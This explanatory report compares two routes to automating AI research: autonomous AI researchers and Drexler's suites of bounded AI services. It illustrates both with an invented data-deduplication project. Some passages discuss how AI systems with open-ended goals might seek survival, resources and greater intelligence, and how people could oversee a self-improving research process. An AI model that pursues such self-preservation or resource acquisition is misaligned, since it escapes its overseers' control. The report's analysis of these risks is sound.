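# Automated Workers and Suites of AI Services: Two Routes to Automating AI Research

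## What AI research consists of, and what automating it means

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the scientific and engineering work that makes AI systems more capable. At the leading companies, most of it concerns large models, which are programs that acquire their abilities by processing vast amounts of text, code and images in a stage called training. Researchers look for better ways to train these models, engineers write the software and assemble the data, and both run experiments to test their ideas. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026) also counts the design and manufacture of better chips, to the extent that the chips improve AI. The report came out of a July 2025 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University.

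AI systems have helped with this work for years, but people now hand over more of it. Technical staff at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic give tasks to agents, which are AI systems that take many steps on a computer by themselves, writing code, running it and reacting to what happens. If this practice goes further, an AI system might take over a researcher's whole job, including entire projects. Or people might keep running the research while a large collection of AI tools does the pieces, each within limits that people set. Without knowing what a researcher does all day, it is hard to judge whether the collection could match an AI system that replaces the researcher.

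### One project in six phases

Economists who study automation usually begin by breaking a job into tasks. Their standard tool in the United States is O∗NET, a database of about 1,000 occupations, but it is far too coarse for AI research. Its first task for computer research scientists, "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", covers nearly everything that anyone at an AI company does. *Toward an O∗NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, provides a finer list for this field, with more than sixty tasks in six categories that follow the research cycle. OpenAI has since sorted its staff's use of agents by the same scheme, and its *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the categories as decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate.

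An invented project shows what happens in each phase. Suppose a researcher at an AI company suspects that near-identical passages in the training data waste computing power, or compute. She wants to know whether a model trained without them does as well for less money. Working alone, one phase at a time, she finishes the project in 100 hours. The hours are invented too, in round numbers to keep the arithmetic easy.

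She spends 5 hours on direction. She could use her time and the company's chips on a dozen other questions, and she has to guess which would pay off. Epoch's category also includes deciding whether to continue a project and where to put resources.

She spends 15 hours designing a test of her hunch. She has to decide how similar two passages must be to count as duplicates, how many models to train, how large they should be, and what to compare them against. She also has to decide, before she sees any results, what result would change her mind.

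Building takes 35 hours, the largest share. She writes the filter that finds the duplicates, discovers that it also throws out legal boilerplate and song lyrics, and fixes it. She then prepares two versions of the dataset and the code that will score the models.

The running phase takes 20. She launches the training runs and watches them, because one may crash overnight and another may stop learning. In a large company, this phase employs many more people than her example suggests. Epoch also counts maintaining big clusters of chips and the systems that serve finished models to the public as part of it.

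Analysis takes the next 15 hours. The model trained on filtered data does better on most tests but worse at recalling exact wording. These differences might be real, or they might be due to chance in a small sample or a bug in the filter. The researcher spends the last 10 hours writing up the results, giving a talk, and answering questions from colleagues who must decide whether to use the filter for the company's next big model.

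Real projects are less orderly, and a puzzling result in the analysis can send everyone back to the design. The proportions are at least not absurd, though. In Epoch AI's small earlier study, *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, six of the researchers interviewed stressed the importance of planning and forming hypotheses, and the interviewees' descriptions of their work suggested that this part goes quickly. A few hours of choosing can thus determine how useful the other ninety or so are. OpenAI similarly says of its own research that capabilities advance when all the steps go right together, and that a failure at any one can hold up the rest.

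### Engineering and research taste

Frontier companies, which build the most capable models, divide most of this work between research engineers and research scientists, though the two jobs overlap in practice. According to Toner and colleagues, engineers write experiment code, monitor runs, look for bugs and efficiency gains, build simulated environments and collect data. Scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results, rank ideas and allocate compute.

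The tasks on the scientist's list mostly require research taste, meaning skill at choosing which questions and experiments are worth the effort. Taste matters most in direction and design. Building and running are mainly engineering, and everyone shares the work of communication. Analysis is harder to place. Toner and colleagues treat analysing results as closer to engineering but give the interpretation of surprises to the scientist. This division seems right, since computing the two models' scores is engineering, while deciding whether the drop in exact recall is a bug or a discovery takes judgement.

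| Phase | Hours in the invented project | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | 5 | Research taste |
| Design | 15 | Mostly research taste |
| Building | 35 | Mostly engineering |
| Running | 20 | Mostly engineering |
| Analysis | 15 | Engineering to measure, taste to interpret |
| Communication | 10 | Both |

This division of labour is only loosely a ranking of difficulty. Toner and colleagues list the tasks in roughly rising order of sophistication: engineering, running experiments, coming up with ideas, and strategy and leadership. But they add that these levels overlap, since planning a whole new software system can be more demanding than running a simple experiment.

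The lower rungs of the ladder are far easier to test, which matters when interpreting the evidence. For example, *EXP-Bench* (2025), which tests agents on AI experiments, gives the agent a research question and a description of the method. The agent then has to design the experiment, write the code, run it and draw a conclusion. Because the question is supplied, a perfect score would not show whether the agent could have found a worthwhile one itself.

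Insiders disagree about how long taste will remain a human advantage. OpenAI staff still think they are better than AI at picking promising directions, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian press account of the company's November 2026 figures. One of them, who works on the early stage of model training, agreed that this is true now but was not at all sure it would last. Epoch AI expected this sort of disagreement and divided its list especially finely around tasks that need taste, such as deciding whether to use a training recipe at larger scale.

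### Helping with a task, doing it, doing all of them

People in this field use "automation" to mean different things. Toner and colleagues use "automated AI R&D" for any use of AI that accelerates the work, and they deliberately do not distinguish between helping researchers and replacing them in cases short of full automation. That is reasonable for a report on a whole industry, but it means two people can agree that AI research "is being automated" while one pictures researchers working faster and the other pictures AI doing the work without them.

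Epoch AI's rating scale is more useful for distinguishing the meanings. It runs from 0, where AI adds nothing to a task, to 5, where AI does the task with little or no human involvement. At 2, the AI assists, while a person mostly directs the work and reviews everything. At 3, the AI does large parts of the task, and the person makes the decisions and combines the results. At 4, the AI leads, completing most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output.

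If the researcher in the invented project writes the filter herself while an AI system suggests code, the AI is assisting her. If she describes the filter, leaves, and returns to working, tested code, the AI has automated the task. Full automation means that AI systems do every task in all six phases, choose the question, judge the answer and start on the next project, with no human step in between. No single rating on Epoch's scale expresses this, because the scale applies to one task at a time. Even if AI systems rated a 5 on the filter, the training runs and the statistics, a person would still have to decide whether the project was worth doing and carry results from one phase to the next. Those jobs also belong on the list of tasks, because leaving them out makes automation look more complete than it is.

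The phrase "end to end" is especially confusing because it can describe work on a single task or the whole research process. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude led 26% of its model research and development. The Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) explains that "led" meant Claude could complete most of a given task "end-to-end from a high-level prompt" under human supervision, which is very close to Epoch's definition of a 4. Full automation would require a researcher that is end-to-end in the broader sense, doing everything from choosing the question to judging the result.

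In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sets a very high bar for automation. He writes of "no-human-involed AI R&D", meaning a system powerful enough that it could plausibly build its own successor autonomously. This test is about what the system could do, so a company could have such a system and still not have fully automated its research, if it kept people in charge of every important choice.

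A list of human tasks may not match the work AI systems would do, as Epoch AI acknowledges. Some tasks may disappear. For example, AI systems that share information in other ways may not need the memo that takes up part of the researcher's last 10 hours. Future systems might also make progress in ways that look nothing like human research, and the six phases would not describe that work at all.

### The feedback loop

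AI research produces better versions of the AI systems that help to do it. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the resulting feedback loop in its *Technical primer*, published in November 2026: as AI systems improve, they can take on more of the research, which may in turn yield better systems. Automating a hospital's billing, by contrast, gets bills out faster and may save a lot of money, but it does not improve next year's billing software.

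A loop in this sense can speed up progress a little and then level off if each round of improvement makes the next only slightly easier, or if the easy discoveries run out first. Participants in the CSET workshop had at least four different views of how progress might go, ranging from an explosion of capabilities to rapid progress with people still at its centre. I. J. Good, an early computer scientist, wrote in 1964 that the first machine smarter than people would set off such an explosion.

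Two further features set AI research apart from other work. First, a company can run as many copies of an AI system as its chips allow, whereas it has to find, hire and pay each additional top scientist. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought puts the number of people now behind the biggest innovations at perhaps "double digits", and imagines thousands or millions of AI copies at that level. Second, Toner and colleagues point out that AI companies' staff know their models' strengths and weaknesses, choose tasks to suit them, and naturally build and test new models on the work they do all day. One employee at the workshop had used internal AI tools to make about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have built by himself.

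AI research is also easier to automate because much of it happens on a computer, though not all of it does. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* gives the example of negotiating for a collection of undigitised scientific papers, which an AI system may not manage for some time.

Toner and colleagues report that some observers consider this less novel than it sounds, comparing AI research tools that people direct to modern programming languages, which replaced machine code. Those languages also made it quicker to write software, including the software for better programming languages. The comparison is fair for assistance but weakens as humans do less of the work, because programming languages don't propose experiments. Epoch AI notes that, on some definitions, an intelligence explosion could begin well before full automation, since AI would probably already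 be speeding up the research substantially.

"Recursive self-improvement" refers to the strong form of the loop, but people use the term loosely. AISI uses it for the case where the process needs no human intervention. OpenAI's November 2026 follow-up, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), applies it to any process by which AI accelerates the development of future AI. On that broad definition, it began years ago, when researchers first had one generation of models write code for the next, as the Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun told the Los Angeles Times. This report uses the term strictly, to mean AI systems developing their successors with no human step, except where a source uses it otherwise. No case meeting that definition was publicly known by October 2026. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*,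 found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successor.

### Two routes

An automated worker is an AI system that can take over a human researcher's or engineer's whole job and choose its own intermediate steps. Nobody would need to divide the hypothetical project into tasks for it, and it might even come up with the project itself. If told to make training cheaper, it might think of removing duplicates from the training data, design the test, build the filter, run the models, notice the loss of exact recall, investigate it and report back, abandoning two worse ideas along the way. A company could then run many copies of it.

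A suite of AI services covers much or all of the field without an automated worker. Each service delivers a result on request, within set limits of task, time and resources. *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration*, an online essay, lists tasks that AI could do to speed up research without an autonomous researcher: turning instructions into code, running experiments once the code exists, checking for suspicious logic, spotting anomalies in data, and monitoring runs and raising an alarm. People choose the direction, pass work from one service to the next and decide what the results mean. Together, the people and services form a composite research organisation.

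In principle, automated workers and a suite of AI services might cover the same 100 hours. Each task that an automated worker performs could have its own service, and a service could even help people choose a research direction by proposing ten and ranking them. But it is uncertain whether such a suite could do all the research that automated workers could, how much slower it would be with people still making the decisions, and whether it would set off the same feedback loop.

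## The automated worker

Since the 1950s, writers have imagined machines that take over a researcher's job, but they have disagreed about what the machine would replace, how good it would have to be, how much it could cost and whether a person would still set its goals. A company could therefore have an automated worker by one definition and be years away from one by another.

### From the ultraintelligent machine to the remote colleague

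I. J. Good's standard is the highest. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines such a machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better ones. It isn't really a replacement for an employee, because it would outdo everyone at every intellectual activity, not just at building AI. The definition doesn't include a price.

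I. J. Good expected people to direct the machines, at least at first. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), people use a good enough machine to design a better one, and Good thought the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), people educate the machine, teach it how it is built, and then ask it for a larger and more economical successor. In 1965 he called the ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

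A machine that automates AI research could be far less capable than this. It would have to match the people who now build AI at their work, but it could be bad at unrelated tasks such as writing poetry.

Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, lowered the standard to a competent professional. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimates how much computing power it would take to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. One form TAI might take is what Cotra calls a "virtual professional", a program that can do roughly everything economically productive that an educated person can do remotely from a computer, much faster and at similar or lower cost. The cost condition matters because even a perfect substitute for a researcher wouldn't replace many researchers if it cost ten times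 their salary.

Cotra also describes an "automated scientist/engineer", for the case where AI changes the world by speeding up research. It would do the hardest parts of the work, including learning about new ideas and applying them. It would need to work with very little human help, since human researchers couldn't keep up with it.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, described a "drop-in remote worker" in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. This AI system would join a company, go through onboarding like a new hire, message its colleagues and use the firm's ordinary software. Given a big project, it would work on its own for the equivalent of several weeks and then deliver the finished project.

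Other definitions cover only the work of people who build AI. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson define ASARA (AI Systems for AI R&D Automation) as systems that can fully automate every task in AI R&D, from formulating research questions to refining the finished model. Eth and Davidson say we can think of these systems as able to substitute for any remote R&D worker at a leading company.

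Those two descriptions aren't quite the same. A large enough collection of separate services might do every task even if no single service could take over anybody's job. This difference matters a lot for comparing workers with services, but it may not matter much for Eth and Davidson's question of whether software progress would accelerate by itself once the work is automated.

The term ASARA has also been used more loosely. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers and told them that ASARA meant AI systems able to "meaningfully contribute" to developing frontier models. They chose the looser wording to avoid leading the interviewees, but a good coding assistant would satisfy it. The interviewees mostly described a progression in which AI first speeds up researchers, then handles parts of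 projects under human direction, and finally runs complete research cycles. Only the final stage would be ASARA in Eth and Davidson's sense.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, roughly separates the engineering in AI research from the research taste. Its "superhuman coder" does the coding but doesn't come up with the ideas or rank them. The definition is unusually exact. Using 5% of its compute, a company could run thirty times as many copies as it has research engineers, and each copy would finish coding tasks thirty times as fast as the company's best engineer. That is nominally 900 times the coding labour. A later milestone, the "superhuman AI researcher", does all the thinking in AI research at the level of the best human, and cheaply enough to run many copies.

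OpenAI's goals are vaguer. It defines its automated research intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI says it reached this goal in September 2026. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* describes the intern as a layer of agents that work in parallel around human researchers, who decide what needs doing.

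OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'* quotes chief executive Sam Altman, who called it "a legitimate AI researcher" in an October 2025 livestream. Fortune (2026) describes a system that could set its own research questions, while OpenAI describes one that works under human supervision. Both could be true, since doctoral students set their own questions and are also supervised. But OpenAI hasn't said how good the system must be or what it may cost, so outsiders will find it hard to check whether the company has succeeded.

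| Definition | What it replaces | Standard | Cost | Who sets the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultraintelligent machine (1965) | All intellectual work | Far beyond the cleverest person | Unstated | People, if the machine is docile |
| Virtual professional (2020) | Any remote job an educated person can do | That person, but much faster | No more than the person's | Unstated |
| Drop-in remote worker (2024) | A remote employee | A capable hire who can work alone for weeks | Unstated | The employer |
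| ASARA (2025) | Any remote R&D worker at a leading AI company | Whoever it replaces | Unstated | The systems choose the research questions |
| Superhuman coder (2025) | Coding for AI research | The best engineer, 30 times faster | 5% of compute for 30 copies per engineer | Researchers |
| Superhuman AI researcher (2025) | All the thinking in AI research | The best researcher, but faster | Low enough for many copies | The system chooses the research questions |
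| OpenAI's research intern (2026) | Well-defined tasks of up to a few days | Completing the task | Unstated | Researchers |
| OpenAI's AI researcher (goal for 2028) | Research work, scope unclear | Unstated | Unstated | Unclear, under human supervision |

A manager can "set the goal" by telling a system to make training cheaper and leaving every experiment to it, or by specifying the experiment herself. An automated worker has to be able to work from the vaguer instruction, as a human researcher does. It needn't choose the company's aims, because most human researchers don't choose those either.

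We can test this by replacing a researcher on a team with the AI system, giving it the same instructions, access and colleagues, and leaving everyone else's job unchanged. If the team's work doesn't suffer and the company doesn't pay more, the system is an automated worker for that job. If a colleague now has to write out the system's assignments in detail, or check results he used to trust, the system has taken over some of the researcher's tasks but given the colleague more work. OpenAI's intern would fail this test in most research jobs, and the superhuman coder would pass only where the job consists of coding.

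### Fitting into an existing job

The main attraction of a drop-in worker is that a company can use it without reorganizing its work. A company that buys separate AI tools has to decide which tasks to give them, connect them to its systems and teach its staff what to do with the output. Aschenbrenner thought this might take so long that drop-in workers would arrive before companies had finished integrating the weaker tools. The economic effect of AI might then come fairly suddenly.

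AI companies have already changed how they work without a drop-in worker. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours to help researchers with experiments that weren't working. According to OpenAI, agents turned out to be very good at this troubleshooting, attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions so that it could work on other improvements. The evidence is anecdotal, but it illustrates how automation can proceed without replacing anybody, since the support engineers had one less task and did more of their other work.

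Economists would expect this, because they tend to break jobs into tasks. Anthropic bases its economic scenarios on a standard model in which AI automates or assists with a growing share of the tasks people do. Holden Karnofsky takes a similar approach to science on his blog, Cold Takes. His term PASTA refers to AI systems that can essentially automate all the human activities needed to speed up scientific and technological progress, whether or not any one of those systems could hold a job.

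The drop-in worker may face competition from software that looks nothing like an employee. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) raises this possibility for "virtual employees" in general, and adds that the AI now replacing human workers tends to be limited to specific domains. Fitting into an existing job is therefore an advantage mainly for organisations that can't or won't rearrange the job, whereas AI companies routinely do.

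Even a perfect replacement for one researcher would leave the rest of the organisation unchanged. Jobs in a laboratory depend on each other, and a brilliant designer of experiments contributes less when the engineers are slow. If an AI system replaced the engineer on a project like the hypothetical one about near-duplicates in the training data, the filter would be ready sooner, but the project would still have to wait for its share of the chips, and the team would still have to convince whoever decides what goes into the next big model.

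Eth and Davidson get around this by having their systems substitute for *any* remote R&D worker, presumably including those who manage the others. That is closer to replacing a whole department than one of its members. It makes their definition much stronger, but the drop-in worker was appealing because a company could adopt it without changing its organisation much, and replacing the whole research staff is a large change.

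### Context, and work that nobody listed

The researcher removing duplicates discovers early on that her filter also throws out song lyrics. When the new model turns out a couple of weeks later to be worse at recalling exact wording, she suspects the filter. A service that only analyses results would have this detail only if someone had passed it along, and whoever wrote the handover note might have left it out as too trivial.

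Keeping track of a project for that long is demanding. In four of the interviews Field and colleagues conducted in August and September 2025, researchers cited the length of the tasks AI can handle as a key measure of progress. They described a path from the software tasks of one or two hours that AI could handle at the time to research projects of forty hours or more, and the invented project takes a hundred hours.

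Still, an organisation doesn't have to store its memory in a worker. The filter's history could go into a log that every service reads. Laboratories already keep records, partly because human researchers forget things, are away or leave. With a single worker, nobody has to decide in advance which details to record, which is especially useful in research, where nobody knows which details will turn out to matter. But this advantage shrinks when a company runs many copies, because copies on different projects also have to share what they have learned.

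A worker's ability to handle tasks that nobody thought to list is harder to replace. Cotra argued that an AI that could stand in for an arbitrary human would probably need to learn new skills on the job as efficiently as a human does. The systems of 2020 were far from that. AlphaStar trained on the equivalent of 400,000 years of play of the video game StarCraft, while human professionals take a few years. GPT-3, an early large language model, had processed about 3,000 years' worth of reading but was still much less useful than a person in almost every job that involves language. These figures show how inefficient training was, but they don't limit what a model can learn after training. Cotra guessed that a transformative model would acquire its own way of learning during training.

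*Remote Labor Index* (2025) tests AI agents on remote work projects. It argues that, unlike electronic calculators, which replaced human calculators but could do no other work, an AI that automated all current remote work "without overfitting" (without being narrowly fitted to those jobs) would probably share many of people's general cognitive skills, and so could take on new jobs as they appeared.

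This seems right, but it depends heavily on the condition. Even according to the same discussion, an AI could get a perfect score on the index and still do worse than people at kinds of work the index leaves out. The argument is also about how broad a system's abilities are, and a system can have broad abilities without working as an employee. People could give unfamiliar problems to an equally flexible model one request at a time, though they would first have to notice the problems.

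### Copies

Companies could copy an automated researcher, which they can't do with their best human researcher. *AI and the Economy* (2026) lists characteristics that set AI labour apart from human labour, including that it runs without fatigue, replicates almost instantly and works in many places at once, at relatively low marginal cost.

The numbers can get very large, because training a model takes so much more computing than running it. Cotra's estimates from 2020 give a rough idea. She assumed that a transformative model would need about 10¹⁶ operations to do what a person does in one second. In the scenarios she gave the most weight, which scale up the kind of neural network already in use, her median estimates for training it started at about 10³¹ operations. Suppose the training takes a year, which is about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds. The company's chips then have to perform about 3 × 10²³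 operations per second. Once training ends, the same chips could run

3 × 10²³ ÷ 10¹⁶ = 3 × 10⁷,

or about 30 million copies at human speed. This is a calculation about a hypothetical model, and in practice the copies couldn't have all the chips, because the experiments they proposed would need many of them. But even a small fraction of 30 million would dwarf any research staff in existence. Forethought similarly expects that, shortly after ASARA arrives, companies will be able to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones.

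Some writers already count agents as workers. Hyperdimensional's newsletter essay *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that the effective workforces of the leading AI companies will grow from a few thousand to hundreds of thousands, and attributes to OpenAI a plan for hundreds of thousands of automated "interns". Such counts can mislead, because an agent that needs someone to define its tasks is not equivalent to a human colleague. OpenAI reported that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. eWeek points out that this figure measures how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents can replace.

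The copies are also not always cheap. OpenAI reported that the median researcher by agent usage was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices outside customers pay, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, those amounts come to $150,000 and $1.75 million. The company pays less than its customers do, and the agents may well be worth it, but a definition of the automated worker omits something important if it doesn't include cost.

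A very large group of copies might also be hard to organise. Good wondered in 1962 whether brains above a certain size, real or artificial, would run into "insuperable problems of organisation", as businesses and countries can. He was inclined to doubt it, and he expected machines to communicate better than human committees, which have to rely on speech. If the original overrates a certain kind of experiment, all hundred thousand copies will too, whereas a varied human staff might not share that weakness.

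Copying also makes it hard to say how many AI systems there are. Good wrote that if machines communicated closely enough, it would be "a matter of definition whether we had one machine or several". The name ASARA is plural, but people who talk about "a single AI researcher" could mean one job, like the one Aschenbrenner's remote worker fills. They could also mean one model. In its guide to Cotra's report, Epoch AI explains that her "transformative model" is a single model whose impact comes from running many copies, and adds that in reality the impact needn't come from just one model. Or they could mean one system made of many parts, like Good's linked machines.

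There is an economic reason to expect one model to do most of the work. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2023), which models how AI affects human workers, assumes a single AI throughout because compute is general-purpose hardware that anyone can rent, so competition should push it towards whichever AI performs best. But the paper considers two opposite cases. In one, the AI works autonomously and can do everything that a person with the same knowledge can do. In the other, it can only give advice.

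Whether a company has automated workers therefore doesn't depend on how many models it has. It could use one model to fill a thousand jobs, or build a thousand bounded tools on the same model for its researchers to use, but only the first would let it manage without the researchers.

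## Suites of AI services

A company could also automate its research without building anything that resembles a researcher. The fullest account of this approach is *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. K. Eric Drexler shared its chapters online between 2016 and 2018, largely in response to discussions among people who worried about advanced AI. Many of them pictured a single machine with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning it could do more or less any intellectual task a person can. It would have its own goals in the world and rewrite itself to become ever more capable.

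Drexler considered this a needlessly hard and risky way to get powerful AI. His alternative, "comprehensive AI services", is a growing collection of systems that each perform particular tasks. Eventually the collection covers every task people want AI to do, including building new systems.

### Bounded tasks

A service, in Drexler's sense, is a task that a system performs for a client, which can be a person or another program. In a self-driving car, for example, the component that plans the route ahead is a client of the component that recognises pedestrians. Services typically deliver a bounded result using bounded resources in a bounded time.

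His favourite example is translation. A translation system takes in a text, returns it in another language, and then stops. Doing this well may require a lot of knowledge, since translating a geophysics textbook takes some geophysics, and the system could end up with more knowledge than any human translator. But the extra knowledge only improves the translation and doesn't give the system goals that extend beyond the task.

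This matters because of a well-known worry that intelligent machines with very different goals might all try to stay in existence, gain resources and become more intelligent. Around 1990 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky pointed out to Drexler that a machine with the modest goal of playing the best possible game of chess might try to convert every resource it could get into chess-playing machinery. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later generalised the point, arguing that survival, resources and greater intelligence would usually help an AI system achieve whatever goal it has.

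Drexler replies that this holds only for goals of indefinite scope that concern the indefinite future. Suppose a chess program has to return a move within ten seconds, using one chip. A plan to take over a chip factory could help only long after the deadline, and any computing time used on the plan would make the move worse. Drexler therefore argues that developers who select the components of a development system for speed and low cost will tend to weed out such planning.

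This argument is about what bounded tasks require, but training might still produce a system with tendencies that its task doesn't require. Drexler accepts that groups of services could develop unintended, agent-like behaviour, and that there is no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents. Tasks are also bounded to different degrees. A human researcher's two-month project has a deadline and a budget, but a service's limits are tight enough that someone else decides what to do next.

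A service also doesn't have to learn while it works. Learning and competence are separate, though people confuse them because they usually come together in humans. Drexler asks us to imagine a brilliant scientist who takes a drug that stops her forming long-term memories. She could still solve hard problems, and we would still call her intelligent. This separation is routine in software. Developers can collect records from many copies of a system, use them to train a new version centrally, test it and send it out, without any copy having to modify itself. If 100,000 self-driving cars pool their records, they gather a given amount of driving experience 100,000 times as fast as one car would.

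### Services that build services

Building a service involves many smaller jobs. Drexler's list includes interpreting what people ask for, requesting clarification, suggesting designs, building and testing the system, monitoring it in use and upgrading it.

In the hypothetical training data project, the researcher needed a filter that finds near-identical passages. One service could ask her how similar two passages must be to count as duplicates. Others could propose a design, write the code and test it on difficult text such as legal boilerplate. Each service would stop when it finished its task, and together they would have produced the filter, which is itself a new service.

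The process becomes recursive when the new service helps to build AI systems. A service that writes code can help to improve a service that runs tests, which can then test the next version of the code-writing service, so both improve without either rewriting itself. Drexler describes the regress as "loopy, not infinite", meaning that services can help to build one another without an endless chain of builders.

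His full argument that automating AI research needs no self-modifying agent goes roughly like this:

1. AI research consists of many technical tasks, such as developing training methods, creating benchmarks and designing chips. These tasks are loosely coupled, and none of them requires a system that can do everything.
2. Advances in AI will allow people to automate or speed up all human tasks, a bit at a time.
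3. The research tasks that AI can't yet do are human tasks, so AI will eventually automate or speed up those as well.
4. Designing an AI system for a bounded task is itself a bounded task, so a service can do it.
5. Any AI system able to improve itself would first have to be good at building AI systems. Its developers could simply apply that skill to their ordinary research.
6. So AI research can feed on itself without a self-modifying agent. Such an agent is something the research process might produce, and the process doesn't need it as a component.

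The argument relies heavily on the assumption that AI will help with all human tasks. Drexler labels this a hypothesis, and anyone who thinks AI will never acquire research taste should reject it. He also didn't expect full automation soon. In 2019 he wrote that fundamental innovations and decisions about what kinds of design an automated search should consider would depend on human insight for some time. He still thought that automating the narrower work could greatly speed up the testing of people's ideas.

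I find no such assumption behind the point about self-improvement, which is stronger.

The skill of building AI systems has to exist before a machine can use it on itself, and a company with that skill would hardly wait until then to use it. This shows that recursive improvement doesn't require a self-modifying agent, but someone may still build one. Drexler thought people probably would unless others prevented it, because so many want to, and some writers argue that agents would outcompete tools.

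The claim that research tasks are loosely coupled is the most open to doubt. If research is full of connections like the one between the discarded song lyrics and the loss of exact recall, dividing it among services will cause serious problems, even if each service is excellent.

Drexler also has an unusual view of people's role in a fully developed system. He distinguishes participating in research, which can slow it down, from guiding and monitoring it. People guide research by setting objectives and assessing results. They monitor it by watching things like the flow of information and the use of resources, and intervene if something looks dangerous. He thinks people could do both from outside the central research loop, so that basic research on algorithms and training methods could run at full speed.

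A composite, in which people carry work from one service to the next, would then be only an early stage. In its final form, the suite could do the research with no human in the loop, even though no part of it was an automated worker. Fast, recursive progress would be compatible with human control only if guidance from outside the loop is enough. For example, a researcher who checks the results once a month may find that the services have worked all month on a question she would have dropped on the first day.

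### Generality in the whole

Drexler attributes general intelligence to the collection of services as a whole. No single service has to do everything, as long as the collection can supply one for any task that comes up. He imagines a coordinated pool of AI resources that could do theoretical physics and biomedical research, discuss what people want, design spacecraft and develop the next generation of AI systems. Most of us would be inclined to call that pool general AI, even if no single system in it were generally intelligent.

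Companies already work a bit like this. A chemical manufacturer needs organic chemistry, finance, mechanical engineering and customer relations, and probably nobody there has mastered all four. Specialists can learn their subjects in parallel because most of what a chemist knows doesn't depend on what an accountant knows.

The comparison favors services somewhat too much, though, because the chemist and the accountant each have general intelligence as well as a specialty. Either of them might notice an absurd delivery date in a contract, and they can clear up a misunderstanding by talking to each other. A company made of narrow programs would need some other way to catch such errors and resolve misunderstandings.

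Drexler also sketches how a suite could match tasks to services. AI systems often represent things as long lists of numbers, called vectors, arranged so that similar things have similar vectors. Suppose that **t** is the vector for a task and **s** the vector for a service. A common measure of how well they match is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (**t** · **s**) ÷ (|**t**| |**s**|)

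The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way, and close to 0 for most unrelated pairs when the vectors have many components. The suite sends each task to a nearby service. If there isn't one, the task goes to a service that adapts existing services or builds new ones, which takes longer and requires a fuller description of the task. That service is backed by an even slower and broader set of services that carry out AI research.

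This could work well for a task someone has already described, but it is less clear how it would help with a task nobody has noticed. For example, the suite receives no request to check the song lyrics until some person or program suspects that they matter.

Holden Karnofsky's 2021 definition of PASTA, short for "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", covers only the result. It doesn't specify where the generality lies, so one system could do the work or thousands could. He introduced the term partly to avoid arguments about AGI. Defining it by the result is sensible for forecasting AI's effects, since a cure for a disease is equally useful whichever kind of system finds it. But a company deciding what to build has to choose between the designs, and anyone who wants to know where people could intervene has to know which design is used.

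### The tools that came first

Some of the tools that sped up AI research weren't intelligent at all. A neural network, the kind of program behind most modern AI, contains many adjustable numbers. To train it, researchers need to know how a small change in each number would affect the network's error. These rates of change make up the gradient. For a tiny network with two adjustable numbers, *w*₁ and *w*₂, the output might be

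*y* = *w*₂ *f*(*w*₁*x*),

where *x* is the input and *f* is some fixed function. If *E* is the error, the rate of change for *w*₁ is

d*E*/d*w*₁ = (d*E*/d*y*) × *w*₂ × *f*′(*w*₁*x*) × *x*.

That is easy enough, but real networks have many layers, and anyone who changed the design had to work out the formulas again. *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, Drexler's 2025 restatement of his view, describes how researchers used to derive and program gradients by hand for each family of models. The software library Theano and its successors then automated this work. That opened the field to far more people and, together with large datasets and faster chips, helped start the boom in neural networks.

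Automatic differentiation shows that a narrow tool can change a whole field. It is weaker evidence for a feedback loop, because that also requires AI to improve the tools, and better neural networks didn't produce better automatic differentiation.

Architecture search comes closer. A network's architecture is its overall design, such as how many layers it has and how they connect. In a typical search, an AI system proposes designs, ordinary software builds and tests them, and the test scores influence the next proposals. Drexler cited several such projects from 2016 and 2017 as early examples of automated AI research. People still had to define the range of designs that the system could consider. (AlphaEvolve, a later Google DeepMind system, searches over computer programs.)

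Researchers also automate the choice of training settings, such as how much to adjust the network at each step. With three settings and ten possible values for each, trying every combination takes 1,000 training runs. Better methods use the results so far to choose the next combination, or start with short runs and abandon the poor ones. *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* estimates that these methods often save a factor of ten or more, which would reduce the 1,000 runs to about 100. That doesn't make research ten times faster, because researchers do many other things.

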